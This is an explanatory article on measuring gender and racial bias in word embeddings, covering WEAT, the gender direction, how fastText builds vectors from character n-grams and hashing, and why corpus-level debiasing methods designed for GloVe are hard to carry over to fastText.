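# Bias in subword-based word embeddings such as fastText, and why it is hard to predict or remove

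## What are word embeddings, and how is their bias measured?

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector), typically about 300 of them, that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text by tracking which words appear near which others, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Embeddings let software treat *physician* and *doctor* as nearly the same, and developers have used them in web search, sentiment analysis and tools that process job applicants' CVs.

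The three best-known programs for making word embeddings, word2vec, GloVe and fastText, produce static embeddings, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence, regardless of what it means there. A contextual model, such as BERT or a large language model, computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word based on the sentence around it.

While word2vec and GloVe learn a separate vector for each word, fastText adds up vectors for the short runs of characters in the word's spelling. These runs are one kind of subword, a unit smaller than a word that has its own vector, and words with similar spelling share many of them. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019), in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, suggested that this reliance on spelling may make fastText more resistant to some of the social biases in its training text. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics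 Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, added that it may also make fastText harder to debias, with implications for contextual models, which also use subwords. Each paper offered its suggestion to explain patterns in experimental results, and neither tested it directly.

### How training produces the vectors

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the two training schemes behind word2vec. One of them, skip-gram, goes through the text word by word and adjusts each word's vector so that it better predicts the neighbouring words. Skip-gram is usually trained with negative sampling, a shortcut introduced in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013).

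Skip-gram keeps two vectors for every word. The word vector *u* serves when the word is the one doing the predicting, and the context vector *v* serves when the word appears as somebody else's neighbour. The score for a word *w* and a possible neighbour *c* is their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results:

score(w, c) = u(w) · v(c)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the score into a probability that *c* really is a neighbour of *w*. Training pushes this probability towards 1 for pairs that occur in the text and towards 0 for pairs of *w* with words drawn at random, the "negatives". For each real neighbour the program tries to make the following quantity small:

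log(1 + e^(−score(w, c))) + the sum, over the random words n, of log(1 + e^(score(w, n)))

Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per real neighbour worked well on small training sets, and that 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones.

This example shows one training step with invented two-number vectors. Let the word vector of *nurse* be (0.5, 1.0) and the context vector of *hospital* be (0.4, 0.8). The score is 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Because *nurse* appears next to *hospital* in the text, the probability should be 1. It is 0.27 too low, so the program adds 0.05 × 0.27 × (0.4, 0.8) to *nurse*, where 0.05 is the step size. This moves *nurse* to about (0.505, 1.011). If *hospital* had been one of the random words, the program would have subtracted 0.05 × 0.73 × (0.4, 0.8) instead. It adjusts the context vector of *hospital* in the same way.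 Over millions of such steps, *surgeon* also moves toward *hospital*, so *nurse* and *surgeon* become similar even if they never appear next to each other.

CBOW, the other form of word2vec, predicts the word in the middle from the average of its neighbours' vectors. GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) first counts how often each pair of words occurs together in the whole corpus. It then fits the vectors so that the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a constant for each of the two words, is close to the logarithm of that count.

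Researchers mostly compare two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

### What counts as bias

Differences between vectors carry information too. If you subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and add the vector for *woman*, the word nearest the result is *queen*. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied this kind of arithmetic to word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles and found the analogy in their title. In the same vectors, father was to doctor as mother was to nurse.

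This famous example is weaker evidence than it looks. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the standard code never returns any of the three input words, so it could not have produced "man is to computer programmer as woman is to computer programmer". When they removed this restriction, the method gave that answer, and its completion of "he is to doctor as she is to…" changed from *nurse* to *doctor*. Removing the restriction also cut accuracy on a standard analogy test from 74% to 21%, often because the method returned an input word, such as *king*. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases, but they object to using analogies to find them.

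A better definition compares a word's distances to *man* and *woman*. *Nurse* lies close to *woman*, but it also lies fairly close to *man*, since all three words refer to people. Bolukbasi and colleagues count it as bias when a word that has no gender by definition, such as *nurse*, lies closer to one than the other. This excludes words like *brother*, which should be closer to *man*. As a hypothetical harm, they describe a search engine that could rank John's student web page above Mary's nearly identical one for a computer science query because the vector for *John* lies closer to computing terms.

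Counting how often words occur together can give a misleading measure of bias, because people tend to mention what they find unusual. The phrase *male nurse*, for example, is several times more common than *female nurse*, so a simple count would suggest that nursing is a male occupation. Embeddings partly avoid this problem by drawing on all the contexts in which a word appears.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

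The most common measure of bias in embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which infers people's associations from how fast they pair words with categories. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

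The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, of equal size (say, technical and caring occupations), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female terms). The association of a single word *w* is the difference between two average cosines:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The test statistic compares the two target sets:

S(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

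The effect size *d*, the number that most papers report as the amount of bias, divides the difference in means by the spread:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

A permutation test checks whether S is statistically significant. It pools the target words, splits them in half in every possible way, and computes S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits whose S exceeds the observed value.

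With invented cosines for four occupations, the calculation goes like this:

| Word | cos with *he* | cos with *man* | cos with *she* | cos with *woman* | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer (X) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12 |
| programmer (X) | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08 |
| nurse (Y) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.22 − 0.38 = −0.16 |
| librarian (Y) | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 − 0.26 = −0.04 |

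The statistic S is 0.20 − (−0.20) = 0.40. The two means are 0.10 and −0.10, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.11, so *d* is 0.20/0.11, or 1.83 using the unrounded standard deviation. Four words can be split into two equal sets in six ways, and no split has a larger S than the observed one, so p = 0 by the definition. A more cautious convention also counts the observed split, which gives p = 1/6. Four words are therefore too few to establish significance, but eight words in each set allow 12,870 splits, which is enough.

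*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an early draft of the WEAT paper, gives the maximum value of *d* as 2.0. This holds if the standard deviation divides by the number of words. Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians often do, lowers the example's *d* from 1.83 to 1.58. The absolute size of the differences does not affect *d*. If every *s* in the table were a tenth as large, *d* would still be 1.83. A high *d* means that the two sets of words separate cleanly, but the gap between them may be very small.

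Caliskan and colleagues ran ten tests, which later papers cite by number. Tests 1 and 2 check harmless associations, comparing flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons for pleasantness. Tests 3 to 5 compare European-American with African-American names for pleasantness. Test 6 compares male and female names on career and family words. Test 7 compares mathematics with the arts on male and female terms, and test 8 does the same for science and the arts. Test 9 concerns mental and physical illness, and test 10 concerns young and old people's names. On GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, all ten results were in the same direction as those from human subjects, with effect sizes from 1.06 (test 7) to 1.81 (test 6).

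These numbers can't be compared directly with the human ones, because the "subjects" of a WEAT are words rather than people. Some of the associations the method detects are accurate. In a related test by Caliskan and colleagues, how strongly 50 occupation words were associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. They call any prior association a "bias", including the association of flowers with pleasantness, and call it "stereotyped" only when it comes from aspects of culture known to lead to harmful behaviour.

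*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises caution with WEAT because Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that results depend on the choice of word lists and on how often the words appear in the corpus. A newer objection is that WEAT relies on the cosine, which is a fair measure of similarity only if the vectors spread roughly evenly in all directions, and often they do not. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.19 between randomly chosen vectors in GloVe and 0.997 in the contextual model GPT-2. When they rescaled the vectors of seven models to even out the spread and repeated the ten tests, more than 30% of the 70 results changed from significant to non-significant or the reverse. Some effect sizes rose and others fell.

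The static embeddings in that study were GloVe and word2vec, so it doesn't show how much fastText scores would shift. The concern still applies to any comparison between fastText and word2vec, because two algorithms can spread their vectors differently even when trained on the same text.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues used a more geometric method. They took ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he*, *woman* and *man*, and *Mary* and *John*, and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences are not parallel, partly because the words have uses besides marking gender (*man* is also a verb and an exclamation). But when they applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of vectors varies most, one line accounted for far more of the variation than any other. This line is the gender direction, *g*.

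The gender component of a word is its projection on *g*, which is the dot product w · g with both vectors scaled to length 1. A word vector at right angles to *g* has a projection of zero. For an invented word vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), the projection is 0.48. Bolukbasi and colleagues average the absolute values of these projections over words that ought to be neutral, and call the result the embedding's direct bias. For 327 occupations in the Google News vectors, it was 0.08.

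They ranked occupations along the simpler line from *he* to *she* and found *homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* at the female end, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* at the male end. They left out words such as *businesswoman*, whose spelling shows the gender. Positions on the line agreed moderately with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation is (a rank correlation of 0.51) and closely with positions in a GloVe embedding (0.81).

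Projection and WEAT are closely related. For vectors of length 1, projecting a word w onto the difference between *she* and *he* gives cos(w, she) − cos(w, he), up to a constant factor. This difference is the WEAT association score for w when each attribute set contains one word. Projection describes a single word, while WEAT also compares groups of words and tests whether the difference between them is significant.

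Projection also misses bias in the similarities between gender-neutral words. *Receptionist* is much closer to *softball* than to *football*, although none of the three words is gendered by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this indirect bias, and they calculate that the gender component accounts for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*.

### Bias in applications, and where debiasing can act

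WEAT and projection are intrinsic measures: they look only at the vectors. Extrinsic measures look at the errors of an application that uses the vectors, and compare them between groups of people. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use two. Recall is the share of true cases that a system finds, and a gap in recall between groups violates what the fairness literature calls equality of opportunity. Precision is the share of the system's positive answers that are correct; equal precision goes by the name of predictive parity. (The formula for predictive parity in their appendix is in fact the condition for equal false-positive rates, a different quantity, but they describe their measurements as gaps in precision.)

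One of their tasks is coreference resolution, working out what a pronoun refers to. Suppose a system correctly links *he* to *the farmer* in 80 of 100 sentences, but *she* to *the farmer* in only 65. The recall gap is 15 percentage points, and the system is worse at recognising women as farmers. In hate speech detection, low recall for one group leaves abuse of that group online, and low precision means that much of what the system removes was harmless.

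A lower WEAT score does not necessarily bring smaller gaps of this sort, though much work on debiasing has assumed that it does. The application goes through its own training and may or may not use any given feature of the vectors. *POLAR* (2026), which applies association tests to vectors for individual social media users, repeats an older warning that intrinsic scores can be unstable or only loosely connected to harm in use.

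Debiasing means reducing the measured bias, which developers can do in three ways. They can change the training text (the corpus) by removing, adding or reweighting sentences before training. They can change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that it also penalises unwanted associations. Or they can adjust the vectors after training, for instance by removing the gender direction from words that should be neutral. The choice depends partly on resources. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observe that a large company with its own data will train embeddings from scratch and can change the text first, whereas a small one may depend on vectors trained by others and can then change only those vectors.

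## How does fastText build a word's vector from its spelling?

fastText is an open-source program that Facebook's AI research lab released in 2016. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016) described its method for word embeddings in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*. They started from a weakness of skip-gram: because every word has a separate vector, whatever training learns about *kind* does nothing for *kindness*. In English this is a minor nuisance. But most French verbs have more than forty forms and Finnish nouns have fifteen cases, so many forms turn up too rarely in a corpus for skip-gram to learn good vectors for them.

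### From letters to a vector

The program first adds a mark to each end of the word, so *where* becomes `<where>`. The marks let it tell a prefix or suffix from the same letters in the middle of a word. It then lists every run of three to six consecutive characters, counting the marks. These runs are called character n-grams, and *where* has 14 of them:

- three characters: `<wh`, `whe`, `her`, `ere`, `re>`
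- four characters: `<whe`, `wher`, `here`, `ere>`
- five characters: `<wher`, `where`, `here>`
- six characters: `<where`, `where>`

The whole word is the fifteenth unit. A word of L letters has 4L − 6 n-grams if L is at least three. The program has no dictionary of roots and endings, and most of the n-grams it lists, such as `ere` and `wher`, mean nothing by themselves.

Each unit *g* has its own vector z(g), and the word's vector is their sum:

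u(w) = sum of z(g) over all units g of w

Training is the same as in skip-gram, except that this sum replaces the single word vector in the score for a word *w* and a possible neighbour *c*:

score(w, c) = sum of z(g) · v(c) over all units g of w

For example, fastText represents the short word *he* with four units. With invented two-number vectors, these are `<he` (0.2, 0.1), `he>` (−0.1, 0.3), `<he>` (0.1, 0.1) and the whole word (0.2, 0.1), which add up to (0.4, 0.6). If the context vector of *hospital* is (0.4, 0.8), the units contribute 0.16, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.16 to the score, for a total of 0.64. The largest contribution comes from `he>`, which is also part of *she* and *the*.

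In the score, only the target word's vector is built from its spelling. The context vector v(c) is learned for the whole word, as in word2vec, so *her* and *teacher* share no parameters when they appear as neighbours of another word.

### Two million slots

Storing a vector for every n-gram in a large corpus would take a lot of memory. Bojanowski and colleagues therefore use a table with a fixed number of slots, two million in their experiments, and assign each n-gram to a slot with a hash function, which turns a string into a number in a repeatable but effectively arbitrary way. In the code that Facebook released, the function goes through the n-gram byte by byte, mixing each byte into a running number and multiplying by a large constant. The final number is divided by the number of slots, and the remainder gives the n-gram's slot. Each known word instead has its own row in a separate part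 of the table.

Two unrelated n-grams can land in the same slot, which is called a collision, and from then on they have one vector between them. *Memory-Efficient FastText* (2025) gives the expected number of occupied slots when N distinct n-grams fall at random into B slots:

occupied = B × (1 − (1 − 1/B)^N)

With two million n-grams and two million slots, about 1.26 million slots are filled and 740,000 stay empty. About 63% of the n-grams share a slot with another. With ten million n-grams, nearly every slot is filled, and the average is five n-grams per slot. Words can therefore share parameters without sharing any letters, and nobody can see this from the spelling.

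fastText's hash table still has two million slots by default, according to its *List of options*. For users who want a smaller model, fastText's *FAQ* suggests a table of 20,000, where two million n-grams would average a hundred per slot. *Memory-Efficient FastText* calls arbitrary hashing "an avoidable compression policy" and proposes a compact table without collisions. In floret, a variant of fastText from the software company Explosion, users can store each entry as the sum of two or more rows. Two n-grams then have identical vectors only if they share all their rows, though sharing some rows becomes more common. Collisions also occur in some language models that use hashed n-grams, according to *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026).

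### Sum or average?

The published formula adds the unit vectors, but the code that Facebook released divides the total by the number of units. In the example, *he* would have the vector (0.1, 0.15) instead of (0.4, 0.6), and its score with *hospital* would drop from 0.64 to 0.16. For a given set of unit vectors, the division doesn't change cosines or WEAT scores, because dividing a vector by a positive number doesn't change its direction. It does affect training, which depends on the scores, and the result of subtracting one word's vector from another's.

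A third version appeared a year later. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, gave each word a separate vector and added the average of its n-gram vectors:

word vector + (1 / number of n-grams) × sum of the n-gram vectors

Under this formula, each of the 22 n-grams in *teacher* has 1/22 of the weight of the word's own vector, whereas in the released code the n-grams and that vector all have equal weight. Training can compensate for the formula's smaller n-gram weights by making the n-gram vectors longer, so the weights alone don't determine how much the spelling matters.

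A downloaded file also may not match the formula in a paper. The tutorial *fasttext pretrained embeddings subword word representations* (2020) rebuilt the calculation for English vectors that Facebook had trained on web text. For four test strings, two of them gibberish, averaging the word row and the n-gram rows reproduced the official library's output. The file has two million words and two million slots for n-grams, and it uses only five-character n-grams.

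### Which words share n-grams with *her*?

The words *her* and *where* share the trigram `her`. Bojanowski and colleagues correctly point out that the word *her*, which they write with its marks as `<her>`, is a different unit from this trigram, but the pronoun's six n-grams (`<he`, `her`, `er>`, `<her`, `her>` and `<her>`) include both. The released code also gives the pronoun a whole-word row, for seven rows in all.

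| Word | Number of n-grams | Shared with *her* | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| where | 14 | 1 | `her` |
| teacher | 22 | 3 | `her`, `er>`, `her>` |
| father | 18 | 3 | `her`, `er>`, `her>` |
| hero | 10 | 3 | `<he`, `her`, `<her` |
| engineer | 26 | 1 | `er>` |
| he | 3 | 1 | `<he` |
| nurse | 14 | 0 | |

The overlap has little to do with gender. *Father* and *hero* each share three rows with *her*, just as *teacher* does, while *nurse*, the standard example of an occupation that embeddings associate with women, shares none. Those three rows are 43% of the rows that make up *her* but only 13% of those that make up *teacher*. Any training step on one word changes the rows it shares with the others.

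All these counts are for n-grams of three to six characters. In the English vectors that use only five-character n-grams, the only n-gram of *her* is `<her>`, which occurs in none of the other words in the table, and *he* is too short to have any. Longer words can still overlap (*father* and *mother* share `ther>`), but *her* and *teacher* are no longer linked unless their n-grams collide. An explanation of bias that relies on short shared n-grams may therefore hold for one set of fastText vectors but not another.

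Shared n-grams also affect the gender direction, which researchers compute from differences such as *woman* minus *man*. *Woman* has 14 n-grams and *man* has six, and three of them are the same: `man`, `an>` and `man>`. If the word vector is a sum, each of these three appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel exactly. What remains is the following:

woman − man = (11 n-grams and the word row of *woman*) − (`<ma`, `<man`, `<man>` and the word row of *man*)

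So the trigram `man` has no effect on *woman* minus *man*, even though it occurs in *German* and *manager*. But `<ma` and `<man` do not cancel, and *manager* begins with both of them. Projecting *manager* onto *woman* minus *man* therefore includes the dot product of each of these two n-gram vectors with its own negative, which pushes the result towards the male end. The remaining terms may outweigh that push or add to it.

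With averaging, shared n-grams don't fully cancel. Each row of *woman* has a weight of 1/15 and each row of *man* a weight of 1/7, so a shared n-gram is left with a weight of 1/15 − 1/7 = −0.076. This is slightly larger in size than the 0.067 of an n-gram found only in *woman*. Scaling both vectors to length 1 before subtracting, a common step, doesn't restore exact cancellation unless the two sums are equally long.

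### Words that never appeared in training

word2vec has no vector for an out-of-vocabulary word, one that is absent from the training vocabulary. fastText can build one from the word's n-grams, leaving out the whole-word row that it never trained. (Bojanowski and colleagues call this a sum in one place and an average in another; the direction is the same.)

fastText's *Word representations*, the official tutorial, demonstrates this on a model trained on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The misspelling *enviroment* gets a vector close to *enviromental* (cosine 0.91) and *environ* (0.87), with the correct *environment* further down the list at 0.70. *Gearshift*, which the tutorial describes as missing from Wikipedia, lands near *gearing* and *flywheels*.

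Subwords also help with words that are rare in the training data. In the same tutorial, the nearest neighbour of the misspelling *accomodation* in a model without subwords is *sunnhordland*, a district in Norway. With subwords, the nearest neighbour is *accomodations*, followed by the correctly spelled *accommodation* with a similarity of 0.94.

Bojanowski and colleagues examined how an unseen word comes to resemble a known one by comparing the two words' n-grams pair by pair. *Preadolescent* matched *young* through the n-grams around `adolesc`. In *scarceness* and *rarity*, the n-grams of `scarce` roughly matched *rarity*, and the two endings matched each other very well. An unseen word's spelling is the only source of its associations, whether useful or prejudiced. For example, an unseen occupation that ends in *-cher* would take part of its vector from n-gram vectors that training also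 adjusts for *her*.

Many people download fastText embeddings as text files, which list only the finished vectors of known words, not the n-gram vectors. A user who wants vectors for new words needs the larger binary file.

### What the design gained

Bojanowski and colleagues trained fastText and both forms of word2vec on Wikipedia in nine languages. One of their tests was analogies. Semantic questions depend on meaning (*Berlin* is to *Germany* as *Paris* is to *France*), and syntactic ones on grammatical form (*calm* is to *calmly* as *apparent* is to *apparently*). The figures are percentages of correct answers:

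| Language | Semantic: skip-gram | Semantic: fastText | Syntactic: skip-gram | Syntactic: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 25.7 | 27.5 | 52.8 | 77.8 |
| German | 66.5 | 62.3 | 44.5 | 56.4 |
| English | 78.5 | 77.8 | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| Italian | 52.3 | 52.3 | 51.5 | 62.7 |

The syntactic gains are large, and the formula explains much of them. *Calmly* and *apparently* both contain `ly>`, so subtracting *calm* from *calmly* leaves a piece that is also part of *apparently*. Semantic scores improved little, and in German they fell four points. RARE Technologies' *FastText and Gensim word embeddings* found the same pattern on the much smaller Brown corpus of English, with word2vec slightly ahead on semantic questions and fastText well ahead on syntactic ones.

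The loss on semantic questions depends on the length of the n-grams. When Bojanowski and colleagues used only n-grams of six characters, semantic accuracy rose from 62% to 65% in German and from 77% to 80% in English, while syntactic accuracy fell by two points in both languages. Short n-grams such as `her` occur in many words with unrelated meanings, so they plausibly blur meaning. But this experiment measured analogies, so it is only indirect evidence about bias.

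In a second test, Bojanowski and colleagues compared cosines with people's ratings of how similar two words are. fastText did better than both forms of word2vec on every dataset except a list of common English words, where its correlation was 0.71 against 0.72 and 0.73. Gaps that small mean little, because repeated runs of fastText give slightly different results. According to its FAQ, this happens because parallel threads update the vectors in no fixed order. fastText's advantage was clearer on a German dataset (0.70 against 0.61 for skip-gram) and on a list of rare English words (0.47 against 0.43).

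fastText also needs less text. Trained on 1% of English Wikipedia, it reached 0.45 on the rare words, while CBOW trained on all of it reached 0.43. With 5% of the German Wikipedia it scored 0.66 on the German dataset, again ahead of CBOW on the full text (0.62). More text kept improving CBOW, whereas fastText levelled off quickly.

In the 2017 paper, adding subwords made a much smaller difference. Mikolov and colleagues had already reached 87% accuracy on English analogies with a very large corpus and several other refinements, and subwords raised this to 88.5%. The paper also calls the 87% model fastText, after the program that trained it, even though that model had no subwords. Anyone comparing the bias of "fastText" and word2vec vectors should first check that the fastText vectors use subwords.

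### Which n-grams matter most?

Counting shared n-grams shows which words are connected, but not how strongly. Bojanowski and colleagues measured an n-gram's importance to a word by subtracting the n-gram's vector from the word's sum and taking the cosine between the result and the original sum. A lower cosine means the word's vector depends more on that n-gram.

In the invented example of *he* above, leaving out `<he` gives the vector (0.2, 0.5), which has a cosine of 0.98 with the full vector. The cosine is almost 1 without `<he>` and 0.90 without `he>`, so `he>` is the most important of the three.

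In real vectors, the n-grams at the top of the ranking were often meaningful parts of words:

| Word | Three most important n-grams |
|---|---|
| kindness | `ness>`, `ness`, `kind` |
| unlucky | `<un`, `cky>`, `nlucky` |
| starfish | `fish`, `fish>`, `star` |
| anarchy | `chy`, `<anar`, `narchy` |
| Autofahrer (German, "car driver") | `fahr`, `fahrer`, `auto` |

This is good evidence that a few n-grams can dominate a word's vector and that an ending can be one of them, which matters in languages where endings mark gender. It is weaker evidence about *her* and *teacher*, because Bojanowski and colleagues show results only for selected words, and these two are not among them. If the method ranked `teach` at the top for *teacher* and `her>` near the bottom, the three n-grams it shares with *her* would hardly matter. Running the test takes little compute on any fastText model that includes its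 n-gram vectors.

### Is fastText still in use?

Facebook no longer develops its version of fastText. The last release was in April 2020, and the code repository has been archived since March 2024. Others still maintain the method. Gensim, a Python library for text analysis with its own implementation of fastText, had a new release in October 2025. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, offers word embeddings with hashed subwords in a product called BlazingText, which still defaults to two million slots. *Memory-Efficient FastText* is aimed at companies that run such embeddings with very large vocabularies.

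## Why is the effect of a corpus change hard to predict?

A developer who wants less biased embeddings can change the text before training, for instance by removing articles in which all the scientists are men. Choosing the right articles requires knowing how each one affects the trained vectors. The only certain way to measure that is to remove the article and train again, which is far too slow to repeat for each of a million articles. A fast and accurate shortcut exists for GloVe, but it depends on every word having a separate vector, and in fastText words share parts of their vectors.

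### How one training step spreads

Removing a sentence removes the training steps that the program would have taken on it, so it helps to look at a single step first. Suppose the program trains on a word *w* and a possible neighbour *c*. Let *p* be the probability it predicts, and let *y* be 1 if *c* is a real neighbour and 0 if it is one of the random words. fastText multiplies every unit vector of *w* by the same context vector, so all the units get the same adjustment:

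change in z(g) = step size × (y − p) × v(c), for every unit g of w

Any other word, w′, is the sum of its own units. Only the units it shares with *w* have changed, so:

change in u(w′) = step size × (y − p) × (number of shared units) × v(c)

This follows directly from Bojanowski and colleagues' formula, though they do not work it out. In word2vec, two words never share a unit, so the same step leaves the vector for w′ unchanged.

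Take a sentence in which *her* appears near *hospital*. As in the earlier example, let the context vector of *hospital* be (0.4, 0.8), the step size 0.05 and the predicted probability 0.73. Each unit of *her* then moves by 0.05 × 0.27 × (0.4, 0.8), or about (0.005, 0.011). The word vectors change as follows:

| Word | Units shared with *her* | Change in fastText | Change in word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
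| her | 7 (all) | (0.038, 0.076) | (0.005, 0.011) |
| teacher | 3 | (0.016, 0.032) | none |
| father | 3 | (0.016, 0.032) | none |
| engineer | 1 | (0.005, 0.011) | none |
| nurse | 0 | none | none |

A sentence that doesn't mention teachers has moved *teacher* 43% as far as it moved *her*. *Teacher* has moved towards the context vector of *hospital*, which isn't necessarily towards *her*. Whether this makes *teacher* look more female depends on how *hospital* relates to the gendered words, and *father* has moved by exactly the same amount. Hash collisions also link words that have no letters in common.

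These proportions hold if fastText adds the units. If it averages them, as the released code does, a step on *her* moves *teacher* only 13% as far as it moves *her*, because the two words share only three of the 23 units that make up *teacher*. A step on *teacher* then moves *her* 43% as far as it moves *teacher*, compared with 13% under the sum. So *her* has more influence on the other word under the published formula, but *teacher* has more in the released code.

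Words also affect each other in word2vec, but less directly. A training step on the pair *her* and *hospital* also changes the context vector of *hospital*, which alters later steps for every word that appears near *hospital*. In both programs, later training can also undo a change. If the vector of *teacher* has drifted so that it predicts the word's neighbours badly, training on sentences that contain *teacher* will pull it back. A rare word has fewer such sentences to correct it than a common word does.

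### A shortcut for GloVe

In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019) found a way to estimate how much each document contributes to a WEAT score without retraining the embedding. They define a document's differential bias as the embedding's bias when trained on the whole corpus minus its bias when trained without that document.

Their method uses influence functions, a technique from statistics for estimating how a fitted model would change if some of its data changed. At the end of training, the loss is at a minimum, so its gradient (the slope in every direction) is zero. Taking out a document changes the word counts, and with the new counts the gradient at the old vectors is no longer zero. It indicates which way the new minimum lies. How far away the minimum is depends on how sharply the loss curves, and the Hessian, the table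 of all second derivatives, records this curvature. The estimate is:

new parameters ≈ old parameters − (inverse of the Hessian) × (change in the gradient)

The problem is the size of the Hessian. For one of the two corpora, a collection of *New York Times* articles, GloVe has about 86 million parameters, so the full Hessian would have more than seven thousand trillion entries.

Brunet and colleagues got round this by treating the context vectors and GloVe's constants as fixed. The loss for a word *w* is then:

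loss(w) = sum over all c of f(X) × (u(w) · v(c) + b(w) + b(c) − log X)²

Here X is the number of times *c* occurs near *w*, weighted by distance, b(w) and b(c) are the constants, and f gives rare pairs less weight. Only u(w), the word's own vector, can still change. Changing the vector for *physics* therefore has no effect on the loss for *poetry*, and every second derivative that involves two different words is zero. The Hessian splits into one small block per word, each 200 by 200 in the newspaper embedding.

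This saves a lot of work because the program can solve for each word separately and ignore any word whose counts the document didn't affect. WEAT also depends only on its own test words. The test for science and arts has 32, so for each document the program has to update only the ones that occur in it.

In a toy example of the calculation, each vector is a single number, the constants are zero and all counts have equal weight. *Astronomy* has two neighbours: *she*, with a context vector of 1 and a log count of 2, and *telescope*, with a context vector of 2 and a log count of 3. The best value for *astronomy* is 1.6. Removing an interview with a female astronomer might lower the log count for *she* from 2 to 1. The gradient at 1.6 would then rise from 0 to 2. The Hessian is 2 × (1² + 2²) = 10, so the estimate is 1.6 − 2/10 = 1.4. Refitting the vector from scratch also gives 1.4. In real GloVe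 the estimate is only approximate, because the weights change with the counts and the context vectors also move.

### How well the shortcut works

Brunet and colleagues tried the method on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. They used one test of how strongly science and arts words are associated with male and female terms, and another of how strongly musical instruments and weapons are associated with pleasant and unpleasant terms. On the newspaper articles, the initial effect sizes were 1.14 for the first test and 1.32 for the second.

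They could not check the predictions one article at a time because WEAT scores vary slightly between training runs on the same text, which hides the effect of a single article. Instead, they removed sets of 10 to 1,000 Wikipedia articles or 100 to 10,000 newspaper articles, trained five new embeddings for each set, and compared the average result with the prediction. The two agreed closely, with an r² between 0.986 and 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

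These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. They come from only ten sets per corpus and test, all chosen because the method predicted a large effect, and a wide range of effects makes a high r² easier to reach. The method also underestimated the change when removing a set reversed the bias, although it still ranked the sets correctly. A comparison with randomly chosen documents gives stronger evidence for the method. Of the 40 sets it picked out, 38 changed the WEAT score significantly, compared with two of the 36 random sets, which is about what chance would produce.

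The method also did much better than a ranking based on simple counting. Brunet and colleagues built that ranking from a table of how much more often words occur together than chance would predict. Removing its top ten Wikipedia articles lowered the science and arts score by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten articles their own method chose.

A very small share of the documents in a corpus can account for a WEAT score. Removing 1,000 newspaper articles, or 0.07% of the total, was enough to reverse the association of science with men in GloVe. The effect carried over to word2vec, though more weakly. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, word2vec's effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Accuracy on analogies did not change significantly.

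This result shows that a corpus change chosen for one algorithm can work on another. But both algorithms learn a separate vector for each word (the word2vec model was CBOW), and the experiment did not include fastText. Training fastText on the same reduced corpora would be an easy way to test whether subwords weaken the effect.

McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, used the same estimates to reweight documents instead of deleting them. The method gives slightly less weight to word pairs from documents that increase bias and slightly more to pairs from documents that decrease it. On Simple English Wikipedia, this lowered the science and arts score from 0.577 to 0.461 and the instruments and weapons score from 1.04 to 0.964. McGovern tested only GloVe, but says the approach "could theoretically be applied to others".

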